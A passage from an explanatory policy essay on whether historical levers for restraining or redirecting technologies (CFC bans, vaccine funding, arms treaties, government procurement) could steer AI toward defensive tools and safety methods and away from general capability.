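| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test covid vaccines | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives | ethics boards |

These cases are better evidence that social norms can outweigh large benefits. For decades climate scientists treated research on cooling the planet as almost taboo. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. But AI Impacts acknowledges an important weakness in all three cases. The benefits would have gone to society at large, so a company or government that could have kept only a small part of them had much less reason to push ahead.

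Both catalogues also record mainly whether one technology stopped or slowed. Most of their cases name no rival technology, so they provide evidence about pace but very little about order. AI Impacts lists CFCs but has not investigated the case.

### Which conditions AI meets

The older lessons apply to some AI capabilities better than others. Narrow defensive tools, such as programs that repair software, are most like the successful cases, and safety methods, such as alignment techniques, are less like them. General ability is the hardest to steer because one round of training improves many skills at once.

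**A known substitute.** Many defensive tools already work, and some, such as quantum-resistant encryption and computer-checked proofs, mainly need wider adoption. Some safety methods also work, such as removing hazardous biology from training data, but nobody has shown how to control a system far more capable than people. That problem is more like the malaria vaccine in 2004, which still needed much research, than the pneumococcal vaccine in 2007, so a funder would have to pay for research as well as results. No safer substitute offers all the benefits of general AI ability, although narrow tools could replace it for some jobs.

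Some levers worked partly because their goal could be specified clearly. DARPA, for example, could plant flaws in software and count how many each system repaired. A funder can specify some safety methods in the same way, for example by testing how much a model knows about dangerous pathogens. Good behaviour in situations nobody has tested is much harder to specify. OpenAI and Anthropic already disagree about whether perplexity is a suitable measure of general ability. Scharre and Lamberth point out that "no AI" lacks the clarity of "no gas" and compare it to a promise in the late nineteenth century not to industrialise. They think states could agree more easily on limits for particular military uses.

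General AI ability comes closest to meeting the condition of **few producers and a visible supply chain**. A small number of companies train the leading models, and they need expensive chips and large data centres. But AI Impacts notes that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. The condition also stops holding once a company publishes a model's weights. Defensive tools don't need to meet it, because one good producer is enough. Safety methods need only one inventor too, but every developer of a dangerous system has to use them.

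One factor is whether a rule covers rivals, and no binding rule limits the abilities of both American and Chinese models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that agreements on military AI may bring little security without credible ways to check compliance. It cites the difficulty of verifying the ban on biological weapons and the recent expiry of New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. Scharre and Lamberth observe that the United States and the Soviet Union managed complicated arms treaties partly because only two countries had to agree. The leading AI companies are also concentrated in two countries, but more developers would have to take part as cheaper models caught up. Defensive tools can go ahead without such an agreement.

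Governments could act as a large early customer for defensive tools by buying secure software in large quantities and refusing products without it. This might advance those tools as the Navy's early orders advanced light-water reactors. Governments could also require particular safety methods in the AI systems they buy, which would influence companies that want government contracts but have much less effect on those with plenty of other customers. Private demand for general AI ability is already enormous, so another large order would probably do little except speed up its development.

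**Increasing returns.** Sales of capable models pay for more computing power, and the models help with research on their successors. Both make general ability harder to overtake. Such leads may also delay a better approach. Maas cites the idea of a "hardware lottery", in which early funding and attention favoured AI built on hand-written rules and may have delayed neural networks, the basis of today's models, by decades. Defensive tools can build up an advantage too, because each library with a checked proof makes the next secure program easier to build. Safety methods may benefit less if developers have to rework them for each new kind of model.

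**Weak demand for what is restrained.** Demand for general AI ability is clearly not weak. Maas also notes that technologies people gave up often had a long and uncertain path with no profitable products along the way, a single institution in charge, or a hostile public, and that these features are absent or weaker in AI. Demand is weak for some narrow, dangerous abilities. Very few customers need detailed help making a pathogen, so a company loses little business by removing that knowledge. Hacking ability is harder to restrain because programmers want most of the same skills.

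Policies also differ in how much failure they can tolerate. AI Impacts observes that the danger from most past technologies grew with the number of units in use. A CFC ban that missed a twentieth of production would still have protected most of the ozone layer. But if a single AI system could threaten the whole world, stopping nineteen out of twenty developers would leave much of the danger in place.
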